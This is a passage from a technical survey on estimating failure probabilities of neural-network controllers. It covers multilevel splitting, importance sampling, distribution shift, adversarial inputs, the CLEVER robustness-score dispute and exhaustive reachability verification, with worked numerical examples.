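Part-X was the only tool to report probabilistic bounds in 2026, and Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse them in depth. Random sampling provides a simple check. If a random input causes a violation with probability *v*, the first violation takes 1/*v* runs on average. All ten random trials succeeded on the two requirements below with fixed inputs, so their average run counts give a 95% interval for *v*:

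| Transmission requirement | Average random runs | Share of violating inputs, from random runs | Part-X's 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after entering it | 74 | 0.6% to 2.3% | 0 to 0 |
| Stay below 35 for 4 seconds if the engine speed stays low | 157 | 0.3% to 1.1% | 5.8% to 19.4% |

If both methods drew from the same fixed input space, the first pair of bounds is too low and the second too high. The first pair also conflicts with Part-X's own runs, which found violations in all ten trials. If the score is negative at one input and continuous around it, nearby inputs must fail too, so the volume of failing inputs can't be zero.

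Results for another requirement for the five cars conflict in a similar way. Part-X found no violation and returned lower and upper bounds of 0, but ForeSee found violations in eight of ten trials with the same kind of input. Part-X can still help testers decide where to look, but fresh random runs and a Clopper-Pearson interval are a safer way to get an upper limit for a safety report.

### Multilevel splitting

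The third task is estimating a small failure probability. Multilevel splitting does this by using the score to divide the path to failure into stages that are each common enough to measure.

Suppose that most approaches end with a margin of about 3 metres on the gap clause of the braking specification. The program first simulates 1,000 random approaches. It keeps the 100 runs with the smallest margins and sets the first level at the largest of those margins, say 1.9 metres. It then copies these runs until it has 1,000 again.

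The program then has to vary the copies so that they are not all identical. It makes a small random change to the starting conditions and noise of each copy and simulates the result. If the new margin is above 1.9 metres, the program rejects the change. Otherwise it accepts or rejects the change at random, favouring conditions that are more probable under the test distribution. This is called a Metropolis-Hastings update. After enough updates, the 1,000 runs are close to a random sample of all approaches that end with a margin of 1.9 metres or less.

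The closest 10% of this new sample set the next level, perhaps at 1.3 metres, and the process continues until the level reaches zero. Counting a margin of exactly zero as a violation, the failure probability is

$$P(\rho\le 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(\rho\le L_k\mid\rho\le L_{k-1}),$$

where ρ is the robustness value, *L*₁ to *L*_K are the falling levels, *L*_K is zero and *L*₀ is infinite. With five levels that each have a probability of 0.1, the product is 1 in 100,000.

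For small errors, the squared relative error of a product is roughly the sum of the squared relative errors of its factors. If each of *K* stages has *N* independent runs, then

$$\text{relative error}\approx\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-P_k}{N P_k}}=\sqrt{5\times\frac{0.9}{1{,}000\times0.1}}\approx21\%.$$

In this ideal case, 5,000 runs are enough. Plain sampling needs about 2.2 million runs for the same relative error, because it estimates the probability of 1 in 100,000 in a single stage.

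The number of levels has a fairly small effect on the error, as long as reaching each level from the previous one is not itself rare. Ten levels with 500 runs each would also give an error of about 21%, but two levels with 2,500 runs each would give 50%.

Real campaigns need more simulations than the ideal case because every update requires another simulation. If the program makes ten updates to each run at each of the four intermediate levels, it needs about 41,000 simulations instead of 5,000. The runs at each level also descend from only 100 parent runs, so they are not fully independent and the true error is larger than 21%. Testers can measure this error by repeating the whole procedure several times from new random starts. Ten repetitions take 410,000 simulations, which is less than a fifth of what plain sampling needs for one estimate.

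### From image classifiers to robots

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted splitting to single decisions by neural networks. For an image classifier, they make small random changes to an image and estimate how often the network assigns the wrong class. Their score is the network's highest output for any wrong class minus its output for the correct one. The score is negative when the network is right and rises to zero when a wrong class ties with the correct one, so it has the opposite sign to a robustness value.

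The paper also considers a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft by choosing among five steering decisions. Violating any of ten properties corresponds to a situation that causes a collision. On benchmark problems, the paper's estimates reproduced the results of formal verification, and the method handled networks too large for formal verification. The method needs only the network's outputs, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to that of one evaluation of the network.

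A formal verifier stops at the first counterexample, so it gives the same result for a classifier that misclassifies one in 100 changed images and another that misclassifies one in a billion. Splitting distinguishes the two by estimating how often each one fails. It also produces many examples of mistakes, which engineers can inspect or use in training.

If a network never violates the property, basic splitting never ends, because the levels keep approaching zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore choose a minimum probability and stop once the running estimate falls below it. If each stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1 and the minimum is 10⁻¹⁰, the program stops after eleven levels and returns an estimate of 0.

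They correctly observe that any estimate the program might eventually have produced would have been below the minimum, but this applies to the estimate, not the true probability. A violation found by the program is certain, because the network made that mistake. A result of 0, however, is only a statistical estimate, and it can be badly wrong if the program never reached the inputs that cause failures.

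*Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) applies related sampling methods to whole runs and STL specifications. The method works for black-box robots but requires a known probability distribution for the noise. The same noise must also reproduce exactly the same run, so testers have to record every random number the simulator uses, including those that control other drivers.

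The method estimates the failure probability and produces noise sequences that make the robot fail. For some systems, it can also adjust the controller to make failure less likely. Scher and colleagues note that the common falsification toolboxes S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI do not estimate the failure probability.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If *f* is the density of conditions under the test distribution and *g* is the density from which the testers actually draw, the estimate is

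$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1\{\rho(x_i)\le0\}\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Each failure counts less if *g* made its conditions more common, and more if *g* made them rarer.

Suppose the road is icy in one approach in 1,000 and the braking car fails in 1% of icy approaches, so the failure probability is 1 in 100,000. The testers simulate 10,000 approaches, make half of them icy, and see about 50 failures. Ice was 500 times as common in the simulation as on the road, so each failure counts as 1/500, or 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, again 1 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need 5 million runs for the same relative error.

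A poor choice of *g* can make the estimate less precise than plain sampling, as Scher and colleagues point out. This is especially likely with many random inputs. Suppose a run contains 100 normally distributed sensor errors, and the testers shift each mean by 0.3 standard deviations. The ratio *f*/*g* is then a product of 100 factors and varies so much that a weighted average over 10,000 runs can be about as uncertain as a single ordinary run, unless the shift is towards the failures. Webb and colleagues chose splitting over importance sampling for this reason.

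### A confident estimate that is far too low

An imprecise estimate can at least be detected if the weights vary widely. The more dangerous error occurs when *g* concentrates on one kind of failure but the controller can also fail in another way.

Suppose the car measures the gap with a camera and a neural network, and low sun sometimes blinds the camera. The sun is low in one approach in 200, and the car fails in 4% of those. Low sun therefore causes 20 failures per 100,000 approaches, in addition to the one caused by ice. But the testers know only about ice. In their 5,000 runs without ice, they can expect 25 runs with low sun and one failure among those 25. In 37% of such campaigns, they will see no low-sun failure.

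In those campaigns, the estimate stays close to 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3, while the true value is 21 in 100,000. The results don't look suspicious because they include about 50 failures and the interval is narrow. Plain sampling with 10,000 runs could also miss both kinds of failure, but the testers would then report a correct upper limit of 30 in 100,000.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) warns that importance sampling can underestimate the risk of black-box systems without any diagnostic revealing the error. A later version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), calls this "dangerous under-estimation". Engineers can often work out from a simple system's equations where it is most likely to fail, but they can't do this for a large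 neural network, which may fail in several unrelated situations.

Some warning signs are still worth checking:

- The estimate jumps when the testers add runs. One low-sun failure without ice has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of an icy one, and would raise the estimate from 1 to 21 in 100,000.
- A few failures account for most of the estimate.
- Repeated campaigns, or campaigns with different choices of *g*, disagree by more than their intervals allow.
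- A falsification tool finds a violation under conditions that *g* seldom produces.

All of these signs may be absent. In the unlucky 37% of campaigns, the weights are all nearly equal, and adding a few hundred runs would probably change nothing.

A conservative bound avoids the problem by accounting for failures that the testers did not see. In the example, they can treat icy and ice-free approaches as two separate campaigns of 5,000 runs and allow each an error probability of 2.5%. For ice-free approaches, no failures in 5,000 runs give an upper limit of 0.074%. For icy ones, 50 failures give an upper limit of 1.3%, which falls to 0.0013% when weighted by how rarely ice occurs. The combined limit is about 75 in 100,000. This is much higher than the estimate of 1 in 100,000, but the true rate lies below it with at least 95% confidence. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from ice-free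 roads, so the testers should do their next runs there.

Arief and colleagues propose a more elaborate bound for when testers can't divide the conditions so easily. Their method, Deep-PrAE, first collects passing and failing runs and trains a neural network classifier to recognise the conditions that lead to failure. It then finds the dominating points of the learned region, which are roughly the most probable points on each side from which failures can occur. It concentrates sampling around all of these points instead of just one.

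This approach estimates an upper bound on the failure probability rather than the probability itself. If the learned region contains every failing condition, its probability can't be lower than the true failure probability. Arief and colleagues call this guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate, because it guarantees an efficient estimate of the bound but not that the bound is close to the true value. The bound fails if the learned region is too small. A classifier trained only on failures in icy conditions could easily exclude failures in low sun, so the initial runs need to cover a wide range of conditions.

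### When the score gives no direction

Falsification and splitting both assume that lower scores lead towards failure. If many runs have the same score, neither method can use it to choose which to pursue.

The full braking specification has this problem because its speed margin can't exceed 0.5 metres per second. Every approach that ends in a complete stop with a gap of at least 2.5 metres therefore scores exactly 0.5, whether the gap is 3 metres or 10. If more than 90% of approaches end this way, the scores can't identify which 10% are closest to a violation. Webb and colleagues' splitting method would set its first level at 0.5, which every run reaches. The running estimate would stay at 1, and the program would never move to the next level or trigger its stopping rule. Using only the gap clause solves the problem here.

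Gears cause a similar problem in the competition, because a gear is a whole number and often stays the same when the throttle changes slightly. For two of the four requirements on gear changes, ATheNA's team gave the robustness value a weight of zero and used only handwritten goals. With fixed inputs, ATheNA took 86 and 119 simulations on average for those two requirements, while random sampling took 21 and 48.

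Sudden failures are harder to notice. Suppose the car's camera network fails to detect the stopped car once in a million approaches, and the car otherwise stops with a margin of at least 1 metre. A missed detection changes the margin to −2 metres, and no approach produces a margin between −2 metres and 1 metre. An optimiser will move towards the closest ordinary stops, which have nothing to do with the missed detections. Splitting will do the same, with levels that approach 1 metre and never reach zero. With 1,000 runs per level, ten updates per run and a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁰, it will stop after about 100,000 simulations. In about 90% of campaigns, it will encounter no missed detections and estimate the failure probability as 0, although the true probability is one in a million.

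Plain sampling would find this failure no more often in 100,000 runs, but it would give a correct upper limit of 3 in 100,000.

Before relying on a search or a splitting estimate, testers can plot the scores of the first 1,000 random runs to look for ties and gaps. They can also take a known failure, change its conditions slightly, and see whether the score rises gradually or jumps back to an ordinary value. If it jumps, they need a score that changes earlier in the chain of events. For the missed detections, this could be the camera network's confidence that a car is ahead, if that confidence falls before the network misses the car.

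## When conditions change or inputs are chosen to cause failure

Every limit so far assumes that the network does not change and that future runs come from the test distribution. Suppose the braking car fails in a fifth of icy approaches and in no others, and the test distribution makes one approach in 1,000 icy. The car then has an 82% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a violation. If it does, the testers can correctly report a violation probability of at most 0.3%. In a winter when half the approaches are icy, the same car fails in one approach in ten. Statisticians call a difference between the test distribution and the conditions in use a distribution shift.

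### Six racing controllers and three sensor models

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) measured how a shift in conditions affects a small racing car. The car uses 21 laser beams to sense the walls of a hallway, and a neural network turns the readings into steering commands. The car must make a right-hand turn while staying at least a set distance from the walls.

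They trained six networks in a simulator that returned the true distance for each beam plus noise. They then changed only the sensor. In one version, the program dropped five randomly chosen beams for the whole run, a crude imitation of beams that bounce off shiny surfaces and give readings far too large. In the other, a generative network trained on recordings from a real car imitated that car's laser readings.

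For each controller and sensor model, they simulated 50,000 runs and computed a 95% upper limit on the value-at-risk at level 0.9. The sign is reversed as before, so positive values are on the unsafe side, and a result of −0.09 means that at least 90% of runs stay at least 0.09 metres beyond the required distance.

| Controller | Training simulator | Dropped beams | Imitated readings |
|---|---|---|---|
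| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 2 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| 3 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| 5 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 |

All six controllers tested as safe in the training simulator, where even the average over the worst tenth of runs met the requirement, but they tested as unsafe with either of the other sensors. The formula for the limit uses the 91.6% point of the recorded runs instead of the 90% point to allow for sampling error, so a positive limit means that more than 8% of the runs broke the rule.

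Risk in the simulator also did little to predict which controller would do best with imitated readings. Controller 1 had the lowest risk in the simulator and the highest with imitated readings, while controller 6 went from the fifth-lowest risk to the lowest. The rank correlation between the two sets of risks is −0.37, which is hardly distinguishable from zero with only six controllers.

The dropped-beam model was a better guide, especially to the worst runs. Ranking the controllers by conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst tenth of runs, gave the same order with dropped beams as with imitated readings, except that controllers 2 and 4 changed places. Controller 4 shows why the worst runs matter. With dropped beams, it had the lowest value-at-risk but only the third-best conditional value-at-risk, and with imitated readings it fell to fourth on both measures.

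None of these numbers comes from a real car. Cleaveland and colleagues checked the imitated readings by comparing the steering commands they produced with those from real readings on the straight part of the hallway. For all six controllers, these commands were much closer to the real ones than the training simulator's were, although controller 5 still steered quite differently. Dropping beams moved the commands further from the real ones for three of the six. A crude disturbance such as dropping beams can therefore expose a weak controller even if it is unrealistic.

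### Bounding the increase in risk

Cleaveland and colleagues also derived a limit on how much the risk can rise. Suppose the old and the new system run with the same random numbers, and no sample of the two traces ever differs by more than Δ. By the Lipschitz property, the robustness value then falls by at most Δ. If *X* is the old trace and *X̄* the new one, it follows that

$$-\rho(\bar X)\le-\rho(X)+\Delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R\big(-\rho(\bar X)\big)\le R\big(-\rho(X)\big)+\Delta.$$

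The second step works for any risk measure *R* that never falls when every outcome gets worse and rises by Δ when every outcome gets worse by exactly Δ. Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk both qualify. Risk can also fall by at most Δ, so if one controller's risk is at least 2Δ lower than another's in the old system, it cannot be higher in the new one.

Finding Δ is difficult. If the equations of the car and sensor are known, engineers can combine their Lipschitz constants with the network's into a rule of the form Δ(*t* + 1) = *a*Δ(*t*) + *b*, where *b* is the new error that enters at each step. With *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 1 centimetre, the bound after 100 steps is about 1.4 kilometres. In some systems, nearby runs tend to move back together, so the distance between them stays below a fixed limit however long they last. Stable linear systems have this property, but engineers can rarely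 prove it for a car steered by a neural network.

For the racing car, Cleaveland and colleagues therefore measured the difference by running the dropped-beam and imitated-reading models from the same starting conditions 5,000 times for each controller. The largest differences were between 2.6 and 2.9 metres. No two controllers differed in risk by close to twice that, so the comparison rule could not rank any pair. Another run may also exceed the largest of the 5,000 differences, so it isn't a guaranteed maximum.

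A second version of the bound treats the difference as a random quantity Γ and adds its risk, *R*(Γ), instead of its maximum. For controller 6, this gives 0.03 + 0.78 = 0.81 metres, while the measured risk was 0.05. Across the six controllers, the bounds range from about 0.8 to 2.0 metres and the measured risks from 0.05 to 0.12, with each bound at least eleven times the measured risk for the same controller. This is probably because Γ includes every deviation, even harmless ones. A car that is a metre further back in the hallway has a trace difference of a metre but may be just as far from the walls.

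The second version also requires that the risk of a sum never exceed the sum of the risks, which holds for conditional value-at-risk but not for value-at-risk in general. Suppose the old system has a margin of 1 metre in 92% of runs and −1 metre in the other 8%, and the new sensor lowers the margin by 2 metres in a different 8%. At level 0.9, the old system's value-at-risk is −1 and that of the difference is 0, so the bound would be −1. But 16% of runs now fail, and the new system's value-at-risk is actually +1.

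The bounds identified controllers 5 and 6 as the best two for imitated readings. But computing them took thousands of runs of the new system, and Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with those runs could calculate the new risk directly.

### Where the ranking carried over

In the second case study, an underwater vehicle followed a pipeline on the sea floor and scanned it with sonar. If the vehicle got too close to the pipeline or too far from it, it had to return to the permitted range of distances within a set time. Four networks were trained on a simplified, partly linear model, each with a reward that treated a different range of distances as safe. The labels below refer to that range. Each network then made 5,000 runs in the simplified model and 300 in a detailed physics simulator.

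| Controller | Value-at-risk, simplified | Value-at-risk, detailed | Tail average, simplified | Tail average, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −4.4 |
| Range 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| Range 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | 8.8 |
| Range 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | −7.4 | −5.5 |

The controllers' ranking mostly held in the detailed simulator. Ranges 10 and 50, which were almost tied in the simplified model, swapped places on value-at-risk, but the order by tail average did not change. Risk rose for every controller. Range 30 looks safe in three of its four columns, but its average over the worst tenth of runs in the detailed simulator clearly violated the specification.

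The figures from the detailed simulator are best read as estimates, because 300 runs were too few for the paper's formula to give a 95% limit on the value-at-risk. The formula would require the 106th percentile of the runs, which does not exist. About 890 runs would have been enough, or only 29 with the method for a single quantile chosen in advance. The bounds from trace differences, which ranged from 5 to 28 metres, were again too loose to confirm the safety of the three controllers whose estimated value-at-risk was negative.

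A controller can also pass a formal statistical test in one simulator and crash in the next. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternated training with statistical model checking. At each stage, a network had to show with 99% confidence that its violation probability was at most 1% over a region of starting states, which takes 459 runs without a violation. They then enlarged the region and continued training. (They gave every new attempt the full 1% error allowance, so the true confidence is somewhat lower.)

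Two networks for flying a small four-rotor drone passed the first stage, one of them trained with added noise, but neither completed its flight in a more detailed simulator. The networks from the final stage completed three flights in a row in that simulator and then flew the real drone, even in the wind of a large fan. The linear controller, which had been mathematically proven stable for a simplified model, failed on the real drone when the fan was on.

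The final region for the drone had 224 times the volume of the first, but because the system has 12 state variables, it was only about 1.6 times as wide in each dimension. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for moving from simulation to hardware. But the final networks had also trained for longer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the larger region from that of more training.

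### Reweighting the test runs

If testers know how the conditions have changed, they can sometimes reweight the old runs, as Pomalapally and colleagues did with short pieces of road. Suppose 10% of the braking car's 1,000 test approaches were on wet roads, but half will be when the car is in use. Each wet run then gets a weight of 5 and each dry run a weight of 5/9. Reweighted conformal prediction applies these weights to the ranked scores. To find a limit that the next run reaches with 95% probability, the program starts at the lowest score and moves up until it has passed 5% of the total weight. The exact rule also includes the weight of the new run, as if that run had the worst possible score.

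Unequal weights make the sample less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of run *i*. In this example it is 360, so the 1,000 runs are worth about as much as 360 runs from the new conditions.

The method assumes that only the frequency of the conditions changes, while the car's behaviour under each condition stays the same. A wet road in the simulator therefore has to be as slippery as a real one. Every condition the car meets in use must also occur in the test runs. The racing car's training simulator never dropped a beam, so reweighting its 50,000 runs could not have predicted how the car would behave with dropped beams.

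The weights must be correct too. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, a study of learning STL formulas to classify traces, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the weights from recorded traces. For each trace, their program finds the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training traces and the same distance among traces from the new conditions. It then raises the ratio of the two distances to the power of the number of dimensions used to describe a trace. With ten dimensions, a 20% error in the ratio can change the weight by a factor of about six, which helps explain why the program caps the weights. The 95% guarantee holds for the true weights, not for these estimates. The published threshold also leaves out the weight of the new run.

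The reweighted and ordinary methods gave almost the same results on a naval data set and a robot-arm task. Wang and colleagues suggest that their program had already aligned the two sets of scores by adjusting the formula to data from the new conditions. That may well be right, but it means the experiments do not show that reweighting can correct for a substantial shift.

### The worst distribution nearby

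Testers can assume a limit on how much the new distribution differs from the test distribution and calculate the worst case, instead of estimating the new distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, an event with probability *q* under the test distribution has probability at most *q* + ε in use. For example, if the violation probability is at most 0.3% under the test distribution and the distance is at most 0.01, the violation probability in use is at most 1.3%.

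Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, built this allowance into conformal prediction. To keep the probability of a score below the limit at or under δ in the new conditions, the program computes the limit for δ − ε in the old ones. The smallest number of test runs that gives a finite limit is

$$K\ge\frac{1-(\delta-\epsilon)}{\delta-\epsilon}.$$

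For δ = 5%, the required number of runs is 19 without a shift, 49 with a shift of 0.03 and 99 with a shift of 0.04. With a shift of 0.05 or more, no number of runs is enough, because cases that the old conditions never produced might use up the entire allowance for low scores.

Even small changes can use up this allowance. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a robot arm picks up a box from a random position in a square 20 centimetres wide. Moving the square by 1 centimetre along each axis produces a total variation distance of almost 0.1 between the old and new distributions of starting positions. This distance does not depend on how similar a position just outside the square is to one just inside it.

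In another example, an F-16 aircraft has to stay at or above 60 feet, and the standard deviation of random errors in its recorded height grows from 3 to 3.5 feet. Zhao and colleagues allowed a failure probability of 20% and estimated a shift of 0.142, so they had to compute the limit for a failure probability of about 6% instead. In 50 repetitions, only the corrected limit reached the intended 80% coverage.

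That shift of 0.142 is measured on a single number, the error in the predicted robustness value. The total variation distance between the complete traces is at least 0.46, because small differences add up over 106 samples, and with a shift that large no finite limit would exist. Measuring the shift on the scores is valid, since a number computed from a trace can't differ more in distribution than the trace itself, but it requires scores from the new conditions. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift for the robot arm using 800 traces from each set of conditions, and the resulting guarantee doesn't account for the error in that estimate.

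### Fresh runs from use

With 800 scored traces from the new conditions, testers could apply ordinary conformal prediction directly, without assuming anything about the old distribution. This is the most reliable correction when they can collect enough traces. If a thousand independent approaches on real winter roads produce no violation, testers can again bound the violation probability at 0.3%, as long as the road conditions stay the same.

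Reweighting and worst-case limits make more sense when conditions are easy to observe but the controller is hard to run many times. Recordings from ordinary cars can show how often roads are wet and how large the initial gaps are, without the new controller driving a single approach. Neither fresh runs nor worst-case limits help much with rare failures. Showing that the violation probability is below one in a million takes either about 3 million runs without a violation in the new conditions or proof that the shift is smaller than one in a million.

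Robustness values can reveal a shift well before the first violation. Suppose 5% of approaches under the test distribution end with a gap margin below 1 metre, but 20 of the first 100 approaches in use do. A pass/fail record might still show 100 passes, but the conditions have almost certainly changed, because the probability of seeing at least 20 such margins without a shift is less than one in a million.

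### Inputs that someone chooses

All these corrections still treat the inputs as random, but an attacker can choose them. Suppose certain patterns on the back of the stopped car make the braking car's camera network fail to detect it, and these patterns have a total probability of one in a billion under the test distribution. A million random runs have a 0.1% chance of including one, so the testers will almost certainly report, correctly, that the violation probability is at most 3 in a million. Yet anyone who finds such a pattern can print it and make the braking car fail every time.

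Inputs that cause failure can be extremely rare and still very close to ordinary ones. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by the same weight *w*, and each pixel can change by at most *e*. If every pixel changes by *e* in the same direction, the output moves by 10,000*we*. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically moves by about 100*we*. The chance that random changes move the output by at least a tenth of the maximum is below 1 in 10^21. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can produce the maximum change without searching. Real networks are not linear, but their gradients supply the same information for small changes.

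A wide margin on the trace offers no protection against this, because it doesn't limit how much a small change in the camera image can change the trace. Suppose a change of size *d* in the network's input changes the trace by at most *Kd*. The run is then safe against any input change smaller than

$$\frac{\rho}{K}.$$

Suppose the margin can shrink by up to *K* metres per unit of input change. If *K* is 1,000, a run with a margin of 3 metres tolerates an input change of 0.003, whereas if *K* is 1, a run with a margin of 0.2 metres tolerates a change of 0.2. The second run is far harder to attack despite its smaller margin, but the two traces don't show this. Falsification tools can search for a damaging input but can't prove that none exists.

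### The dispute over CLEVER

Researchers on image classifiers tried to estimate this kind of safe distance by sampling. The CLEVER score (short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, starts from the network's margin *g*, its output for the correct class minus its output for a wrong one. If the slope of *g* is never steeper than *L* within a distance *r* of an image *x*₀, then no change smaller than

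$$\min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\,r\right)$$

can make the wrong class win.

Finding the steepest slope exactly is hard for a large network. CLEVER therefore draws batches of random images near *x*₀, computes the slope at each image, and records the steepest slope in each batch. Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in large batches are distributed. CLEVER fits one such distribution, the reverse Weibull, to the recorded slopes and uses its upper end point as the estimate of *L*.

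Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds every input to one of 255 levels before it reaches the network. The network remains as easy to fool, but its output now changes in steps and is flat almost everywhere. The sampled slopes are therefore all zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. Making gradients useless to an attacker in this way is called gradient masking. It may also happen by accident, for example when a unit in the network saturates and the computer rounds its slope to zero.

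The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. Sampling can easily miss these ramps, just as it can miss the one-in-a-billion pattern. If ramps take up one ten-millionth of an input's range, a sample of about 205,000 slopes has only a 2% chance of including one from a ramp.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is meant for designers who can see inside their own network. Such a designer knows about the rounding step and can compute slopes as if that step left the image unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier with 100 images, and masking no longer made the network look more robust. For the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

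This answers the objection only for masking that the designer knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. His main concern was that CLEVER gives no warning of masking that nobody has noticed. Weng and colleagues also note that their average scores were smaller than the average changes an actual attack needed. This is consistent with the scores being lower bounds but doesn't prove it, because a better attack might need smaller changes.

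Hidden masking remained a problem. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reported that researchers who suspected it still had to design a stronger attack by hand for each network, and proposed measuring the degree of masking instead. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers CLEVER as a way to estimate a local Lipschitz constant. That description is fair, as the score can help compare networks but can't certify one.

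### Proving every case

Exhaustive verification of a neural controller works with regions of states instead of single states, and it still needs no test distribution. A program starts with a box containing all the starting states. It calculates a region certain to contain every output the network can give for that box, then a region containing every state the system can reach by the next time step. It repeats this until the time window ends. If none of the regions contains an unsafe state, the program has proved that all of the infinitely many runs starting in the box are safe for that time window.

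The regions are usually too large, and the excess can grow at each step until the regions include unsafe states that no real run reaches. The program then splits the starting box into smaller ones and tries again. The result is a proof, a concrete violation, or no decision.

The 2026 ARCH-COMP competition also had a category for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). One benchmark resembles the braking car. In it, one car is following another at about 30 metres per second when the front car suddenly slows down, and the distance between them must stay above a safe minimum for 5 seconds. All four tools proved this for every starting state in the given ranges, each in less than 4 seconds. The table gives the results of three of the tools on this and other benchmarks, with a dash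 where there is no result.

| Task | Layers of neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 5 of 20 | proof, 3 s | proof, 3 s | proof, 0.5 s |
| Drone reaching a set height | 3 of 64 | proof, 33 s | proof, 58 min | undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 of 64 | proof, 412 s | proof, 135 s | no proof |
| The same, trained on sets of states | 2 of 64 | proof, 2 s | proof, 22 s | proof, 8 s |
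| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | undecided | – | undecided |

The network for the car-following task has 100 neurons, and no network in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can handle larger networks in isolation. In a closed loop, the repeated interaction between the network and the physical system adds to the error. The spacecraft looks safe in simulations, but no tool has proved that it is. For the drone, JuliaReach could find a proof only after shrinking each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

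The way a network is trained can make a proof about it easier. The two networks for the obstacle task are the same size, but one was trained on sets of nearby states and the other on single states. CORA needed 2 seconds for the proof about the first network and almost 7 minutes for the second.

The tools also found violations, including a double-pendulum controller that failed when all four starting values were at the top of their ranges. A uniform random draw puts all four values in the top tenth of their ranges only once in 10,000 runs on average, so testers who sample should also deliberately try combinations of extreme values.

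A proof applies only to the model and inputs that the engineers specified. For a single pendulum, three tools proved that a controller meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the controller as responding continuously and found a violation. In an aircraft benchmark, one starting climb rate was safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but unsafe if the pilot always chose the worst. A proof covers an attacker's changes to the sensor readings only if the engineers include those changes in the model.

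Exhaustive verification can also prove a minimum margin. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, used the fact that a minimum can be written with the standard operation of neural networks, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\min(a,b)=\tfrac12\Big(a+b-\text{ReLU}(a-b)-\text{ReLU}(b-a)\Big).$$

A maximum has a similar form, so the whole calculation of a robustness value can be written as a network whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the trace length. Hashemi and colleagues join this network to copies of the controller and of a model of the physical system, one of each per time step. The combined network takes a starting state and returns the robustness value of the run. If a verifier shows that the output is above 0.2 for every state in the starting set, every run from that set has a margin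 of more than 0.2.

For other kinds of network, they combine systematic sampling with a Lipschitz constant for the robustness value as a function of the starting state. If that constant is 10 and every starting state lies within 0.02 of a tested one, then a robustness value above 0.2 at every tested point proves that all runs pass. The constant must be a proven upper bound, so an estimate from sampled slopes, such as CLEVER's, is not enough. The number of points also grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values for each of four variables has 100 million points.

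The controllers in the 2026 competition receive at most 12 inputs, such as positions, speeds and angles. A controller that used a camera image of only 100 by 100 pixels would receive 10,000.

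## Perception and language models, where the margin is hard to define

A controller that works from camera images also makes the specification harder to write. A program can score "the gap is at least 2 metres" because the gap minus 2 shrinks steadily to zero as the car nears the limit. To score "this image contains a pedestrian", it would have to work from a list of brightness values. Nobody knows a formula for those values that is positive exactly when a pedestrian is present, which is why engineers use a network to find pedestrians.

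The distance from an image to the nearest image without a pedestrian would be a poor margin because it would mostly measure the pedestrian's size in the image. Erasing a distant pedestrian may change 20 pixels, while erasing a nearby one may change 2,000. Testers also can't use the network's own confidence as the margin, because if the network reports a confidence of 0.02 when a pedestrian is present, that low value is the error they are looking for.

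### Specifying the vehicle or the detected objects

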